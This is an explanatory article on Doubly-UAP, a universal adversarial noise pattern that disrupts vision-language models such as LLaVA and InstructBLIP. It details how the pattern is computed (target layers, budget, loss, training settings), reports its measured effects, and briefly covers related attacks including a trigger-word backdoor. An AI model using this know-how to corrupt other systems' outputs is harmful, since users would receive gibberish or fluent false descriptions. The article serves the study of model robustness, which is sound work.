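# Doubly-Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Vision-Language Models

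## What a doubly-universal perturbation is

A doubly-universal adversarial perturbation (Doubly-UAP) is a fixed pattern of faint noise that can be added to almost any image to make a vision-language model answer wrongly, whatever the question. A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text, for example by captioning a photograph or counting the people in a room. Hee-Seon Kim, Minbeom Kim and Changick Kim of KAIST in South Korea introduced the perturbation in December 2024 in *Doubly-Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They found that the noise makes models misdescribe the image or repeat meaningless phrases, but they did not test whether it makes a model carry out harmful requests.

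### From an image to an answer

Builders of VLMs usually join an existing vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, to an existing language model. A well-known example is LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), which Haotian Liu and colleagues presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) and which is one of the main targets of Doubly-UAP. Its encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and its original language model is Vicuna.

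LLaVA crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024). The encoder produces one vector for each patch, and a small adapter network converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives a single sequence containing the system prompt, the visual tokens and the user's question, in that order (*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, 2025), and generates its answer from it word by word. It has no other access to the image, so if the visual tokens are corrupt, it cannot check them against the pixels.

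LLaVA's CLIP encoder stays frozen throughout training, as the more recent overview in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) also notes. The first stage trains only the adapter, and the second trains the adapter and the language model together. The encoder inside LLaVA therefore has the same weights as the one anyone can download, which makes an attack on the encoder alone much more practical than it may sound.

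### Inside an attention layer

CLIP's encoder is a stack of layers, 24 in the version LLaVA uses. Each contains an attention layer, which passes information between patches. A patch of brown fur could belong to a dog, a bear or a rug, but with information from the surrounding patches, its vector can represent something closer to "ear of a dog".

For every patch, the layer multiplies the patch's current vector by three matrices learned in training, which gives a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Queries and keys serve for matching. The layer takes the dot product of one patch's query with another patch's key and divides it by √d, where d is the length of these vectors. The result is a score for that pair of patches. The softmax function then turns each patch's scores into attention weights, positive numbers that add up to one. The value vectors hold the content. A patch's output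 is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all patches stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Suppose the fur patch has a weight of 0.7 on a nearby patch that shows an eye, 0.2 on itself and 0.1 on the background. Its output is then mostly the eye patch's value vector, plus a little of the other two.

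Noise in the image can disrupt attention in two ways. It can shift the weights, so that patches draw on the wrong neighbours, or distort the values, which corrupts the content patches receive even from the right neighbours. Doubly-UAP targets the values in the encoder's middle layers.

### The perturbation and its budget

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail. For an image x, the perturbation is a noise pattern δ with the same dimensions, and the attacker submits x + δ in place of x. The pattern works because it changes the pixels in directions to which the model is unusually sensitive, whereas random noise of the same strength usually has little effect.

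The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any colour value in the image may change (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). Kim and colleagues set it at 16/255. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value may change by at most 16, about 6% of the range. A value of 100, for example, can end up anywhere between 84 and 116. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change every value in the image by the full 16 at once.

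Such a pattern is probably not always invisible. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), people can often just make out a distortion of 4%, which is why specialists call such noise "quasi-imperceptible". It is safer to call a 6% distortion "faint". Kim and colleagues chose 16/255, or about 6%, because it gave the highest success rate of the budgets they tried. They later reported a weaker but still meaningful effect at 8/255.

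### One image, many images, many prompts

The simplest attack fits its noise to one image and one prompt, so it may fail against a VLM when the user asks something else. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, found that noise computed with a single prompt transfers poorly to others. Computing the noise against several prompts together helped, but the gains became marginal beyond about ten prompts.

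Luo and colleagues' own method, the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), keeps the image fixed while adjusting both the noise added to it and the numerical representation of the prompt. It adjusts the noise to bring the model closer to a chosen output, and the prompt to push the model away from that output. Because the noise has to work despite the altered prompts, it becomes effective on a wider range of prompts than the attacker has listed. The altered prompts are used only to compute the noise, and the test prompts are ordinary. Luo and colleagues ran CroPA on three VLMs (OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP) with the same budget of 16/255, mostly with the word "unknown" as the chosen output. They counted a success only when the model's answer matched the chosen output exactly, and CroPA beat the simpler methods on all three models.

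The method produces a perturbation that works across many prompts, but only on the image it was computed from. When Luo and colleagues varied prompts and images together, the success rates were "all near 0", and they left the combined goal to future work. This result is not very surprising, because they had computed each perturbation on a single image, and they noted that using more images should help. A later reproducibility study, *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), pursued that extension by looking for a single perturbation for all images.

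Perturbations that work across many images were studied earlier in image classifiers, which take no prompts. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one fixed pattern could change the label that a classifier gives to most natural photographs. The algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern does not change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to the pattern and trims the result to the budget. It repeats these passes until the pattern works on a large enough share of the set. Patterns computed from 10,000 images with a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale changed between 78% and 94% of labels on 50,000 new images, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, which distinguishes 1,000 classes, a pattern computed from only 500 images still changed more than 30% of labels.

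The term universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) comes from that result. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also made an earlier use of the phrase "doubly universal", for patterns that work across both images and network architectures. The pattern they computed on the network VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on every other network they tried. Kim and colleagues use the phrase for perturbations that work across images and prompts. Other writers use "universal" for prompts alone, so the word is unclear unless the writer says what varies. In *VisInject* (2026), a "universal adversarial image" is a single image that works however the user phrases the question.

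For Doubly-UAP, two things vary. Let f(x, t) be the answer of the model to image x and prompt t. The goal is a single δ such that

$$f(x+\delta,\,t)\neq f(x,\,t)\quad\text{for all images } x \text{ and all prompts } t,\qquad \|\delta\|_{\infty}\leq\epsilon$$

The attack is untargeted: any change of answer will do, and the attacker does not choose what the model says.

Read literally, the condition is too strong, because no perturbation works on all images and all prompts. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues require only that the label change with at least a stated probability, and the success rates that Kim and colleagues report are also below 100%. The inequality is also too easy to satisfy when a system writes free text, since "A dog on a beach" and "a dog standing on sand" are different strings but equally good captions. Any test of the attack therefore needs a rule for deciding when two answers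 differ enough to count. The attack success rate, which is the share of cases counted as successful attacks, means little without that rule.

The condition also assumes one image per query, but some newer models accept several. *LAMP* (2026) covers this case, where an attacker who posts pictures online cannot control which other images the model receives with them, how many there are, or their order.

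### What the attacker needs

Kim and colleagues compute the noise using only the vision encoder. This requires a set of ordinary images and full access to the encoder's weights, inner layers and gradients. The gradients measure how a small change in each pixel would alter the vectors inside the encoder. The method does not require the language model, any prompts, or labels describing the images. CroPA, by contrast, needs gradients through the entire VLM and a set of prompts.

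This design explains much of why the perturbation works across prompts. LLaVA's encoder processes the image separately from the question, so the same perturbed image produces the same corrupted visual tokens whether the user asks for a caption or the colour of a car. Because no prompt is involved, the noise cannot overfit to one. Some answers may still be correct, since they also depend on how the language model processes the corrupted tokens. The effect on answers therefore has to be tested experimentally.

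Kim and colleagues describe the method as "a black-box attack for the LLM", and the label fits only that part of the VLM. In security research, a black-box attacker normally sees only a system's inputs and outputs, whereas Doubly-UAP requires full white-box access to the vision encoder. It needs even less access to the language model than a black-box attack allows, since computing the perturbation never involves querying it. If the target uses a public copy of CLIP or of EVA-CLIP, a retrained relative, the attacker can download the encoder. If the target is a commercial model with an unpublished encoder, the attacker has to compute the perturbation on a different encoder and hope that it transfers.

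Once the pattern exists, applying it to an image takes only addition. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, suggested that an attacker could stick a universal pattern on a robot's camera, superimposing it on everything the robot photographs. Noise made for a single image would not work there, because nobody knows in advance what the camera will see.

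### Two versions and a claim to be first

In June 2026, Kim and colleagues, now with Seokil Ham as a fourth author, released a revised version of the paper under a new title. It renames the perturbation VEV-UAP, for Vision Encoder Vulnerable-Component-Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbation, and focuses more on which parts of an encoder are weakest. It also covers MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2.5-VL as well as the LLaVA models and InstructBLIP. The attack is essentially the same, and the older name is handier.

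The versions of the Doubly-UAP paper differ in what they claim. In 2024 Kim and colleagues called Doubly-UAP "the first UAP specifically designed for VLMs", effective across images and text. This is incorrect as worded, because Lu and colleagues had published AnyDoor, a universal perturbation designed for VLMs, ten months earlier. They described it as universal to both input images and input questions, and tested it on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2. AnyDoor is a different kind of attack, which aims to leave the model's answers unchanged until a trigger word appears in the prompt, and then to make the model print a fixed sentence. Computing it requires the whole model, and when it spreads noise over the full image its default budget is 32/255, twice that of Doubly-UAP. With that budget the model printed the exact sentence in 45% to 87% of triggered test cases, depending on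 the dataset and the number of training samples. In the same month as AnyDoor, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, named "prompt-universal" and "image-universal" as two dimensions of a single perturbation, though they assumed that the images came from a given category.

Two further precedents concern models such as CLIP, which score how well an image and a text match but do not answer questions. In May 2024, Zhang, Huang and Bai (2024) published universal noise against such models, with a budget of 12/255, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models*. They also claimed to be first, while acknowledging an earlier attack, AdvCLIP, which used conspicuous patches against CLIP only. In June, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) followed in *One Perturbation is Enough* with a pair of perturbations, one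 for the image and one that replaces a single word of the text. Both groups also attacked BLIP, a model that writes captions, so their work cannot be set aside simply because matching is a different task from answering. The noise that Zhang and colleagues computed on CLIP modestly lowered BLIP's score on CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality, from 131.4 to 114.8.

Liu, Yang and colleagues presented *Pandora's Box* at NeurIPS in 2024 as the "first attempt" at a universal attacker against real-world VLMs. Their attack is a patch that covers one region of the image, whereas Doubly-UAP spreads faint noise over all of it. The patch steers the model towards a chosen meaning and works across tasks and prompts on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2. The team estimated the gradients using only the models' inputs and outputs, so this is a black-box attack in the ordinary sense, and in that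 respect harder than what Kim and colleagues attempted.

The 2026 revision cites *Pandora's Box* and narrows the claim to universal perturbations based on the vision encoder. This is much easier to defend, but one of Zhang and colleagues' simple baselines is similar. It is a universal pattern that uses only a vision encoder, without text, to push CLIP's final image vectors away from their original positions, and it also had a small effect on BLIP's captions. Doubly-UAP's originality lies in its target, the encoder's inner attention layers. Before Kim and colleagues, nobody in this group of papers had aimed a universal pattern at those layers and tested it on VLMs that answer free-form questions.

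## How the perturbation is computed

To compute a Doubly-UAP, an attacker chooses a vision encoder, normally the one inside the target VLM, and finds the part of it that noise disturbs most, which is the value vectors of the middle layers. The attacker then adjusts a single noise pattern over many images to push those vectors as far as possible from what they are without the noise.

### The objective and the settings

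Write V_l(x) for the value vectors that layer l produces for image x, and L for the set of layers under attack. The pattern is the solution of

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(V_l(x),\,V_l(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr)\right]$$

where the average E runs over the training images. The term inside the sum is the cosine distance between the clean and the perturbed vectors: 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The formula does not fix where the vectors should end up, as long as they move away from where they were.

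Kim and colleagues took 200 photographs from each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and used the resulting 200,000 images in batches of eight. For each batch, the procedure runs the images through the encoder with and without the current noise and measures the cosine distance in the chosen layers. The optimiser, Adam, then uses the gradient to change the noise by a small step that increases this distance, with a learning rate of 1/255. Any value that goes over the budget is set back to the limit of 16/255. Three passes through the images (epochs) give 75,000 updates, and the encoder's weights stay fixed. Later batches tend to undo changes that help with only one photograph, so the noise that builds up works on most of them.

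Each encoder gets its own pattern and its own set of layers: layers 14–17 for the 24-layer CLIP encoder in the LLaVA models, 14–28 for the 39-layer EVA-CLIP encoder in InstructBLIP, and 12–21 for the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL. The computation leaves out InstructBLIP's Q-Former, which extracts visual features from the encoder's output and passes them to the language model.

### The search for the weakest part

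To find the best target, Kim and colleagues divided each encoder into early, middle and late thirds. They computed a separate pattern against the attention weights and against the value vectors of each third, and of all layers together. They then asked the VLMs to name the main object in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and counted a success when the answer was no longer similar enough to the answer for the clean image. The success rates, in per cent, were:

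| Target | Layers | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Early | 65.8 | 45.1 |
| Attention weights | Middle | 88.3 | 67.5 |
| Attention weights | Late | 29.7 | 20.4 |
| Attention weights | All | 31.0 | 18.4 |
| Value vectors | Early | 65.5 | 62.7 |
| Value vectors | Middle | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| Value vectors | Late | 36.2 | 66.4 |
| Value vectors | All | 21.8 | 40.5 |
| Both | Middle | 91.6 | 87.9 |

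On LLaVA-1.5, the choice of layers matters far more than the choice of component. Moving from the middle to the late layers lowers the score by more than 57 points for both values and attention weights, whereas switching from values to attention weights in the middle layers lowers it by only about 5. On InstructBLIP, the two choices matter about equally.

The 21.8% for values in all layers is surprising because "all layers" includes the middle ones. The reason is probably that the objective is an average. The optimiser can raise it by changing the layers that are easiest to change, even if they have little influence on the answer, which leaves less of the budget for the middle layers.

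In a finer search, Kim and colleagues varied the position and width of the range of layers. Width made little difference, but the best position was slightly later than the exact middle, so they chose layers 14–17 for CLIP. They judged every option by the VLMs' answers, which means that choosing the layers required the language model even though computing the noise does not. An attacker who trusts the published layers can skip this step, but one who faces a new encoder may not be able to. The search images came from the ImageNet validation set, which also supplied the images for the main classification and captioning tests, so the settings may suit those tests a little better than they would suit new photographs.

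The 2026 revision extends the comparison to queries and keys and introduces a Representation Robustness score. The score measures how well a component's output is preserved when noise is added to the image, so a low score means the component is vulnerable. In LLaVA-1.5, middle-layer value vectors score 0.410, compared with 0.825 for middle-layer keys and 0.884 for early attention weights.

The middle-layer values stand out in LLaVA-1.5, but less clearly in other models. In InstructBLIP, middle-layer queries are almost as vulnerable as the values (0.730 against 0.733), and in Qwen2.5-VL the components differ little. The middle layers are not always the best place to attack, since early queries and keys in LLaVA-1.5 were more vulnerable in classification than middle ones. The score also does not reliably predict whether an attack will succeed. By score, LLaVA-1.5's middle-layer keys are more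 vulnerable than its early attention weights, but attacks on the keys succeeded in 48.0% of cases, compared with 65.8% for the weights. The score is useful for a first look at an encoder, but it cannot replace a test on the full model.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also targeted value vectors in *V-Attack*, but their aim was to change one object in a picture, for instance a dog into a cat, and leave the rest alone. On every model they tested, this worked better than an otherwise identical attack on the patches' full vectors. Their explanation is that by the end of the encoder a patch's full vector has absorbed much of the rest of the image, while its value vector still mostly describes the patch itself. In one of their examples, the best-matching value vector had a similarity of 0.33 to the word "horse", compared with 0.25 for the best full vector. But they used the last layer's values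 and computed new noise for every image, so their result supports the choice of values but not the choice of middle layers.

*Revisiting CroPA* borrows the idea more directly, by adding a value-vector loss to CroPA. This loss is meant to pull the image's value vectors towards those of a reference picture of the target word, rather than push them away from their clean position. On BLIP-2, with "bomb" as the target, the overall success rate rose from 84.3% to 96.9%. Success meant that the model printed the word, not that it complied with a harmful request. The paper did not test the same loss on another component, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the value vectors.

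The evidence on which layers to attack is more mixed. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked the attention weights of CLIP and similar encoders. In their preliminary experiments, the last layer worked best and earlier layers gave "slightly worse results", whereas Kim and colleagues found that attacking attention weights worked worst in the last third of the layers.

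The difference may arise because Silva and colleagues computed new noise for each image, while Kim and colleagues sought a universal pattern. The end of the encoder is easy to disrupt for single images. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the encoder's final patch vectors one image at a time and cut the CIDEr caption score of LLaVA-1.5 from 115.5 to 7.1, with a budget of only 4/255. Kim and colleagues note that attacks on the final output succeed on single images but carry over poorly to a universal pattern. The middle layers may therefore be the weakest point specifically for universal noise, perhaps because the vectors of different photographs still have more in common there.

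### Why the loss measures direction

Suppose the noise stretches a value vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8). The squared distance is 3² + 4² = 25, but the cosine distance is 0 because the direction has not changed. If the noise instead turns the vector to (4, −3), its length stays at 5 and the cosine distance is 1. The squared distance is now 50, the same as if the original vector had been stretched to about 2.4 times its length. An optimiser can therefore increase squared error just by lengthening vectors, but to increase cosine distance it has to turn them.

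Kim and colleagues tested both losses on the middle-layer values, along with a third loss based on standard deviation. When they asked LLaVA-1.5 for the main object, squared error and cosine distance were nearly equal, at 93.8% and 93.6%, while the standard-deviation loss reached 70.1%. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, cosine distance reached 98.2%, the standard-deviation loss 45.7%, and squared error only 33.8%.

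The ScienceQA figures appear to be plain error rates. LLaVA-1.5 gets 26.6% of these questions wrong on clean images, and the squared-error pattern raised that only to 33.8%, even though it had changed nearly every answer about the main object. Success on one prompt therefore does not ensure success on others, even when the attacker used no prompt to compute the noise. Many ScienceQA questions can probably be answered from their text alone. This fits Mei and colleagues' finding that a model's output attends more to the user's instructions, and slightly less to the image, when it answers questions than when it writes captions.

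An error rate of 98.2% is also much higher than guessing would produce on multiple-choice questions, so the model must have stopped choosing between the options. This fits the meaningless repetition in its printed answers.

The ScienceQA results are also the best evidence for attacking values rather than attention weights. Every other target in the search, including values and weights together, left LLaVA-1.5's error rate between 28% and 34%. Middle-layer values beat middle-layer weights by 64 points here, compared with about 5 points when the question was about the main object. But InstructBLIP gets 45.7% of the questions wrong on clean images, and no target or loss raised that above 55%.

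Mei and colleagues compared loss functions separately, in their attack on single images. With a budget of 2/255, cosine distance lowered the caption score of LLaVA-1.5 to 10.8, while Euclidean distance lowered it only to 46.9. They suggest that a Euclidean loss may concentrate the damage in a few dimensions that the adapter hardly uses, whereas a cosine loss changes the direction of the whole vector. Cosine distance did more damage than Euclidean distance in every test, but with a budget of 4/255, a third loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, did more damage than cosine distance on the question-answering benchmark VQAv2.

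### What changes inside the model

Kim and colleagues plotted the value vectors before and after the attack, with a row for each patch and a column for each dimension. With the noise, vertical stripes appear in the plots for CLIP, so the patches have nearly the same vector. The stripes extend beyond the attacked layers, back to layer 9 and forward to layer 23. In layer 23 they fall in the same places whatever the photograph shows, so the vectors have become alike across images as well as patches. EVA-CLIP's vectors become only partly uniform, and the 2026 revision reports similar distortion in the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL.

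The attention formula shows why this does so much damage. Because a patch's weights add up to one, its output is simply v if every patch has the same value vector v:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}v_j=v\sum_j a_{ij}=v$$

where a_ij is the weight of patch i on patch j. The weights no longer make any difference, and every patch receives the same content. An attack on the weights, by contrast, mixes up the content of the image without removing it. This may be part of the reason why values are the better target. The real vectors are not perfectly identical, and each layer also carries a patch's earlier vector forward alongside the output of attention, so some information about the image can survive.

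The objective rewards any movement away from the clean vectors. It does not require the new vectors to be uniform, and in principle each photograph's vector could move in its own direction. But the noise is the same for all 200,000 photographs, and probably the easiest way for one pattern to override so many different images is to add the same strong signal to each.

The damage then has to get through the adapter to the language model. For LLaVA's original adapter, which is a single matrix W, Mei and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much of it arrives:

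$$\|\Delta z_m\|_F\;\geq\;\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z_v\|_F$$

Here Δz_v is the change in the encoder's output, Δz_m is the resulting change in the visual tokens, and σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W scales any direction. If that factor is above zero, the adapter cannot cancel the change in the encoder's output. But the bound can still be small, and a change in the tokens may not change the answer.

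Kim and colleagues mapped how much of the language model's attention falls on each part of the image. Under the attack, the maps become blurred and scattered in all the VLMs shown, particularly in the deeper layers. The maps come from example images and illustrate the effect without measuring its size.

### Computing time, passes and budget

Computing the pattern took 3.19 hours, compared with 20.42 hours for optimising noise through the whole VLM. Kim and colleagues do not name the hardware, so the speedup of about 6.4 times is more informative than the hours themselves. The method is faster because it leaves out the language model, which is usually by far the largest part of a VLM.

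Mei and colleagues object that Doubly-UAP has "significant pre-training costs". That objection is fair if the attacker has only a few images, but hard to maintain for thousands, because the perturbation is computed only once. Mei and colleagues' own method took 5.3 hours to attack the full COCO captioning dataset at its faster setting. CroPA is slower still. *Revisiting CroPA* reports that it needed more than six hours on a 48 GB graphics processor for 50 images. These comparisons are rough because the hardware differs. Doubly-UAP's 3.19 hours also seem to cover a single run, and the search for the weakest layers took a separate run for each combination of component and layers.

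Attack success peaked after the third pass through the images on LLaVA-1.5 and after the second on InstructBLIP. Success kept rising with the perturbation budget up to 16/255, whereas the single-image attack of Mei and colleagues levelled off at about 8/255. A universal pattern seems to need more strength because it can't exploit the details of a particular image, as single-image noise can.

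## How well it works across images, prompts and models

Doubly-UAP changes nearly every answer LLaVA-1.5 gives and cuts the model's accuracy on question-answering benchmarks almost to zero. It does less damage to InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. There is little evidence about how well it works on VLMs whose encoder the attacker does not have.

### How an attack is scored

Kim and colleagues tested classification and captioning on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that they had not used to compute the noise. For classification they asked each VLM to name the main object in a word or phrase, and for captioning they asked for a sentence of about ten words. They then converted the clean and attacked answers into vectors with CLIP's text encoder and measured the cosine similarity between the two. They counted an attack as successful if the similarity fell below 0.9 for classification or 0.7 for captioning.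 They also reported results for stricter thresholds of 0.8 and 0.6.

This rule counts a changed answer as a success even if the new answer is still correct. VLMs often word an answer differently on a second run, so some answers count as successes without any attack. At the 0.9 threshold, this happened in 3.5% of cases on InstructBLIP, 9.4% on LLaVA-1.5, 22.1% on LLaVA and 42.5% on MiniGPT-4. An attack success rate (ASR) of 50% would therefore be a strong result on InstructBLIP but a weak one on MiniGPT-4, where it is only 7.5 percentage points above the rate without an attack.

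A rough correction is to count only the answers that would have stayed the same without an attack. If f is the success rate without an attack, the corrected rate is (ASR − f)/(1 − f). The correction mostly affects weak attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, it lowers Doubly-UAP's classification score from 96.1% to 95.7% and the best baseline's from 29.9% to 22.6%.

A separate measure, top-k accuracy, tests for correctness by counting how often the true ImageNet label is among the k labels most similar to the model's answer. Without an attack, LLaVA-1.5's answer was closest to the true label only 22.0% of the time, probably because many ImageNet labels are specific breeds or species and the model gives general answers such as "dog". Doubly-UAP reduced this to 1.0%, while the best baseline reduced it to 18.2%.

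The 2026 revision adds a rating by GPT-4o, which compares the clean and attacked answers and scores the factual damage from 1 to 10. A 10 is only for answers that are "entirely hallucinated or nonsensical", so a fluent but false answer can get the same score as gibberish.

The question-answering benchmarks use accuracy, which is easier to interpret. In the tests of layers and losses, LLaVA-1.5's error rate on ScienceQA was 98.2%, which is 71.6 points above its normal rate.

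### Results against the embedding baselines

Kim and colleagues built three baselines by turning existing single-image attacks into universal ones. One pushes the encoder's image embedding away from the text "A photo of" followed by the correct label, another pushes it away from the clean image's embedding, and the third does both. The table compares Doubly-UAP with the strongest baseline in each case. A stronger attack has a higher ASR and leaves a lower accuracy.

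| Measure (%) | Model | No attack | Strongest baseline | Doubly-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification ASR | LLaVA-1.5 | 9.4 | 29.9 | 96.1 |
| Classification ASR | LLaVA | 22.1 | 67.9 | 97.5 |
| Classification ASR | InstructBLIP | 3.5 | 62.9 | 94.1 |
| Captioning ASR | LLaVA-1.5 | 9.2 | 46.6 | 95.3 |
| Captioning ASR | LLaVA | 7.6 | 74.9 | 96.7 |
| Captioning ASR | InstructBLIP | 6.9 | 91.4 | 99.1 |
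| VQAv2 accuracy | LLaVA-1.5 | 80.0 | 69.6 | 0.3 |
| VQAv2 accuracy | LLaVA | 56.6 | 43.8 | 2.1 |
| VQAv2 accuracy | InstructBLIP | 75.6 | 57.7 | 46.8 |
| VQAv2 accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL | 78.8 | 45.7 | 42.8 |

Doubly-UAP beats the baselines in every comparison, but by very different margins. On LLaVA-1.5, the baselines have little effect. On InstructBLIP, the text baseline changes 91.4% of captions and nearly matches Doubly-UAP on two benchmarks. Accuracy on ScienceQA falls to 45.8% with the text baseline and 44.6% with Doubly-UAP, and accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, falls to 26.6% and 26.3%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest VLM in the group, Doubly-UAP's advantage on VQAv2 is only 2.9 points. Attacking the middle-layer values seems to matter most for the LLaVA models.

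The baselines may also be at a disadvantage. CLIP's encoder produces patch vectors and a class token, which is a single vector summarizing the whole image. CLIP compares the class token with text, so a baseline that pushes an image away from a caption has to work through that token, whereas LLaVA's language model receives the patch vectors. In Mei and colleagues' tests on single images, attacking the patch vectors left LLaVA-1.5 with a caption score of 7.1, while the same attack on the class token left it with 25.5.

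They also derived that, under simplifying assumptions including nearly uniform attention weights, a change made through the class token shrinks to at most about 3/√n of its size by the time it reaches the n patch vectors. For LLaVA-1.5, which has 576 patches, this bound is about one eighth.

A universal attack on the final patch vectors would have been a fairer baseline. It might still have lost, because a universal attack on the value vectors of CLIP's last eight layers had a success rate of only 36.2%.

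### Gibberish and wrong answers

Under attack, the LLaVA models repeat meaningless words whatever the task. InstructBLIP still follows the prompt and answers in the right form, but describes things that are not in the picture. InstructBLIP's failure is probably more dangerous, because users will notice gibberish but may believe a fluent caption.

Under attack, InstructBLIP produces coherent captions and LLaVA-1.5 produces gibberish, but the similarity scores don't reflect this difference. InstructBLIP's attacked captions have an average similarity of 0.31 to the clean ones, compared with 0.48 for LLaVA-1.5, so by this measure the gibberish is closer to the original captions.

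The benchmark scores separate them better. As on ScienceQA, LLaVA-1.5 does far worse on VQAv2 than guessing would. It scores 0.3%, even though many of the questions need only a "yes" or "no".

POPE looks like an exception, possibly because of how it is scored. It asks yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in the picture, and the two answers are equally common. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy falls from 85.6–88.1%, depending on the version of the test, to 50.1–51.6%. On MME, another yes-or-no benchmark, its score drops from 1521.2 to 10.8 out of 2000. If the model produces the same gibberish on both, the most likely explanation is that POPE's scoring counts any reply without a clear "no" as a "yes". The 50% would then come from the scoring, not from the model guessing.

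InstructBLIP's POPE scores are more informative because the model still gives proper answers under attack. It scores 69.5% when the absent objects are chosen at random and 61.5% in the hardest version, where they are objects that often appear with those in the picture. Both scores are well above 50%, so the model still seems to receive some information about the image. This is consistent with the value vectors in its EVA-CLIP encoder becoming only partly uniform.

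It is hard to tell from InstructBLIP's 46.8% on VQAv2 how much the model still uses the image. Mei and colleagues' single-image attack cut the caption score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the size that Kim and colleagues used, from 119.2 to 6.5, but left its VQAv2 accuracy at 37.6%. A model whose captions are almost worthless can therefore still answer more than a third of these questions, presumably by relying on their wording and on what is usually true. Much of InstructBLIP's remaining score, and of Qwen2.5-VL's 42.8%, may come from the same source.

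The TextVQA result is more puzzling, because InstructBLIP's score falls only from 32.5% to 26.3% even though the questions are about reading text in the image. Perhaps the prompts included text that separate software had extracted from the image, as is common with this benchmark. That would also help explain why Kim and colleagues report a clean score of 61.3% for LLaVA-1.5, while Mei and colleagues report 39.0% for the same size of model.

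Corrupt visual tokens do not always make LLaVA-1.5 produce gibberish. In Mei and colleagues' examples, it writes fluent captions about food or a game controller that are unrelated to the photograph. Their attack differs from Doubly-UAP in target and budget, so the reason Doubly-UAP causes gibberish is uncertain. One possibility is that it makes the visual tokens so uniform that they no longer resemble anything the language model was trained on.

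### How universal the effect is

There is good evidence that the noise works on images unlike those used to compute it. Kim and colleagues computed it on ImageNet photographs, but VQAv2 and POPE use pictures from COCO, a different collection, and ScienceQA includes diagrams. The noise reduced the LLaVA models' accuracy to below 3% on VQAv2, ScienceQA and TextVQA.

The tests cover a narrower range of prompts than "all prompts" suggests. Classification and captioning used one fixed prompt each. The benchmarks add thousands of questions about counting, colours, written text and arithmetic, but nearly all of them concern the image. Kim and colleagues did not test requests that don't depend on the accompanying image, such as translating a sentence, or long conversations in which the image appears only at the start.

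ScienceQA offers some indirect evidence that the noise works across prompts. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy there fell to 0.7%, so the noise must also have spoiled answers that did not require the picture. For this model, the claim is convincing and probably holds for more kinds of prompts than were tested. InstructBLIP lost only 9.7 points on ScienceQA. On that model the effect depends heavily on the question, as one would expect if the noise damages visual information but leaves the model's language ability intact.

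### Models that share an encoder

A pattern computed on one encoder can be used against any VLM that contains the same encoder. Kim and colleagues computed a single pattern on the 336-pixel version of CLIP and used it in the question-answering tests on both LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 2.1% for LLaVA and 0.3% for LLaVA-1.5. Both models' language models started from Vicuna-13B, so the two models differed more in their adapters and training than in their language models. For classification and captioning, Kim and colleagues paired LLaVA with Llama 2 and a 224-pixel CLIP, and computed a separate pattern for that encoder.

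They also applied one EVA-CLIP pattern to InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. This test is more demanding in one respect, because the two models differ more in how they were trained. But MiniGPT-4's noise floor of 42.5% makes its success rates hard to interpret.

The 2026 revision describes the attack as transferable across models, meaning VLMs that share the encoder on which the noise was computed. Kim and colleagues report no test of the noise against a VLM with a different encoder. Such a test would matter most for commercial systems.

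### An outside comparison with several images

The main outside test of Doubly-UAP comes from *LAMP*, an AAAI 2026 paper by researchers at Virginia Tech. They computed universal patterns on Mantis-CLIP, a VLM that accepts several images at once, and applied them to that model and six others. They perturbed only two of the images in each query, with a budget of 12/255.

The LAMP paper's own attack, also called LAMP, is designed for this situation. It uses gradients from the whole VLM to make correct answers less likely and to disturb the language model's hidden states and attention. A "contagious" term in the objective spreads the damage by making the tokens of clean images draw more on those of the perturbed ones. Doubly-UAP is at a disadvantage because it has no such mechanism and uses only the encoder.

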